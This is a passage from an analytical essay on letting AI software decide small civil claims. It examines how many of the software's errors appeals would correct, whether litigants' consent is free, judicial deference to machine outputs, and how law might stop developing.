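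She acknowledges that her extra appeal in high-value cases adds something close to a fourth level, but it fits inside the first-instance court, perhaps as a separate chamber. She also considers a "zero instance", where AI would decide alone before any court did. She thinks current EU and UK rules don't allow this, but that it could be a reasonable development later.

A legislature that created a zero instance with a full human rehearing might find the ordinary appeal harder to justify. A £400 claim could then be decided by a machine, a judge and an appeal judge, and the extra stages would use up the money saved by the machine. The obvious way to save money would be to restrict the appeal to the second judge. A party who had wanted a judge from the start would then lose some or all of their chance of a second human decision.

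### How many mistakes an appeal corrects

Appeals to a human judge, which supporters of machine decisions often offer as the remedy for the machine's mistakes, can leave most of those mistakes uncorrected if few of the wronged parties appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that software decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong. If a fifth of the wronged parties appeal and 90% of those 100 appeals succeed, judges correct 90 errors and 410 stand.

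If the software's error rate is *e*, a share *a* of wronged parties appeal, and a share *s* of those succeed, the error rate after appeals is *e*(1 − *as*). Here it falls from 5% to 4.1%. The next table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Errors at first | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 500 | 90 | 410 |
| Every wronged party who appeals succeeds | 500 | 100 | 400 |
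| Twice as many wronged parties appeal | 500 | 180 | 320 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 250 | 45 | 205 |

Perfect appeal judges would rescue only ten more people. Getting more wronged parties to appeal helps considerably, and better software helps most of all.

Putting a judge into every case would correct more errors but take much more of her time. In the earlier model of reviewed drafts, the judge corrected half the wrong drafts and introduced errors into 1% of the right ones. With 10,000 drafts and a 5% error rate, that would leave 345 wrong judgments instead of 410. But the judge would have to look at all 10,000 files, while an appeal system needs her only for the cases that somebody appeals.

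Human judges' mistakes also stand when nobody appeals. Vos says the erratic decisions of irritable judges in the past probably attracted no more appeals than those of more reliable judges today. This is his impression, and he gives no figures, but if he is right, people do not reliably appeal when they should. The argument for using a machine therefore has to rest on how often its first decision is right.

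Appeals would also lead a court to underestimate its software's error rate. If the software decided 5% of 10,000 cases wrongly but only 90 appeals succeeded, a manager might report an error rate of 0.9%. Judges who decided a random sample of 200 cases afresh would find about ten errors, which would give a much better estimate.

### Who does not appeal

An average appeal rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 200 of the 500 wronged parties are businesses and 300 are private individuals. If 80 of the businesses and 20 of the individuals appeal, with the same 90% success rate, judges correct 72 of the businesses' cases and 18 of the individuals'. The total is still 410 uncorrected errors, but 64% of the wronged businesses and 94% of the wronged individuals are left with a wrong judgment.

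Some people will not appeal because the amount is too small. For the gearbox customer, €600 may not be worth a fee, a day off work and the risk of paying the garage's costs. Others will not know the decision is wrong. The customer can spot a missing message, but he may not notice that the software applied the wrong limitation period. A well-written judgment could discourage him further, because it gives a convincing reason for a result he isn't trained to question.

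Software has an advantage here because a single successful appeal can expose an error repeated in many cases. If a program misreads a common type of invoice, it will probably do so in hundreds of cases. Once an appeal exposes the fault, the court could search for similar cases and reopen them without waiting for each party to ask. It would need a legal power to do this, because final judgments normally stay final. The winners in those cases may also have already spent the money.

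### Whether consent is free when a judge takes two years

In his August lecture, Vos requires consent that is "freely and fully informed". It is doubtful that a litigant consents freely if the machine takes two minutes and the judge takes two years. A dentist who cannot work with a broken wrist may choose the machine because she needs the money now. The state provides the human judges, and could lengthen the wait by employing fewer of them.

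But a person who chooses speed for good reasons is not necessarily a victim. Claimants already settle for less than their claims are worth to avoid a long wait, and refusing the dentist a quick decision would not get her to trial any sooner. If many claimants chose an AI decision, the wait for a judge might get shorter.

In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that a speed skater had not freely agreed to arbitration, because she had to accept it to compete professionally. A two-year wait for a judge is less drastic than the end of a career, so the ruling does not settle whether a litigant who accepts an AI decision to avoid that wait has consented freely. It does suggest considering what alternative the person had, as well as whether they agreed. A legislature could, for instance, let courts offer an AI decision only where a judge was also available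 within six months and at no higher fee.

Vos predicts that the parties' acceptance of machine decisions will "rapidly become automatic". This is in tension with his requirement, in the same lecture, that people give up a human decision knowingly. People accept most online terms automatically, and few could describe what they agreed to.

Requiring both sides to consent also lets either side veto the software. An insurer that gains from delay can refuse to use it and make the dentist wait. An insurer with thousands of claims could also learn which injuries the software undervalues, and agree to use it only for those. Requiring insurers to accept or refuse the software for a whole year's claims would remove much of that advantage.

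To give informed consent, the dentist would need to know how often the system is wrong in cases like hers, how its awards compare with judges' awards, and what appeal she would have. Vos acknowledges that most countries have not yet built suitable models or tested them for reliability and bias. Until they do, nobody can tell her how often the system is wrong or how its awards compare with judges'.

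### Whether the appeal judge would rely on the machine

An appeal judge may defer to software for much the same reasons as a judge who reviews drafts. Vos expects a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions to end up approving the machine's recommendations under pressure of time and cost. He was describing review before a decision is made, but an overloaded appeal court would face the same pressure.

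The mix of cases would also encourage the judge to defer to the software. In the earlier example, suppose that one in twenty of the parties who rightly lost also appeals. The judge then receives 475 appeals against correct decisions and 100 against wrong ones, so the software is right in more than four cases out of five. She would learn from experience to trust it, because doing so would usually produce the right answer, but this would harm the hundred people the appeal was meant to help.

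A limited review makes this worse because it starts from the machine's reasons, which may leave out the decisive document. In a full rehearing, the court could withhold the machine's decision until the judge had recorded her own provisional view.

Some judges must also remain able to do the work unaided. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, predicts a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise AI. He wants future lawyers to train without it. Training would help, but a smaller group would have to handle appeals from a growing number of claims. Many new judges also now gain experience on small cases. If software decided most of these cases, courts would have to find another way to prepare judges to hear the appeals.

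### Whether the law would stop developing

A system trained on past decisions may keep applying them after society has changed. Vos gave this as one of his reasons for hesitating in 2025, and added that people might eventually become unable to check or question the machine's decisions. In 2026 he argued that humans would remain crucial to developing legal principles, and that human judges would keep "the most difficult and consequential" decisions. Deputat's human supreme court would serve the same purpose.

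This is a good answer for routine claims. A County Court judgment about a parking charge does not bind any other court, so letting software issue it would have little effect on the law's development. The answer is less convincing for new questions, because a case that will change the law may look easy under the old law.

*Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) shows how this could happen. May Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it, and her claim led the House of Lords to hold that manufacturers owe consumers a duty of care. Three years earlier, Scottish appeal judges had rejected similar claims about mice in ginger beer. Software trained on those decisions would probably have classified her claim as simple to dismiss. A human judge would have heard it only if she had appealed and the appeal rules had allowed her to argue that the law should change.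 A rule that allowed only appeals likely to succeed under existing law would have blocked hers.

Consent could further reduce the number of such cases. If parties gave up their right to appeal in return for a quick decision, a new legal question could arise in thousands of disputes without reaching a judge. A legislature could prevent this by not letting parties waive appeals on points of law.

The same problem would arise more slowly with injury damages. Vos's proposed system would work from recent court awards, but if most claimants used it, judges would make fewer awards, and the software would have to rely on old ones or on its own. It could easily adjust old awards for inflation, but it could not detect from them that people had come to take psychological injury more seriously. The random sample of cases that judges decide afresh would supply new awards as well as measure errors, though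 claimants in the sample would have to wait for a judge so that the system stayed up to date for everyone else.
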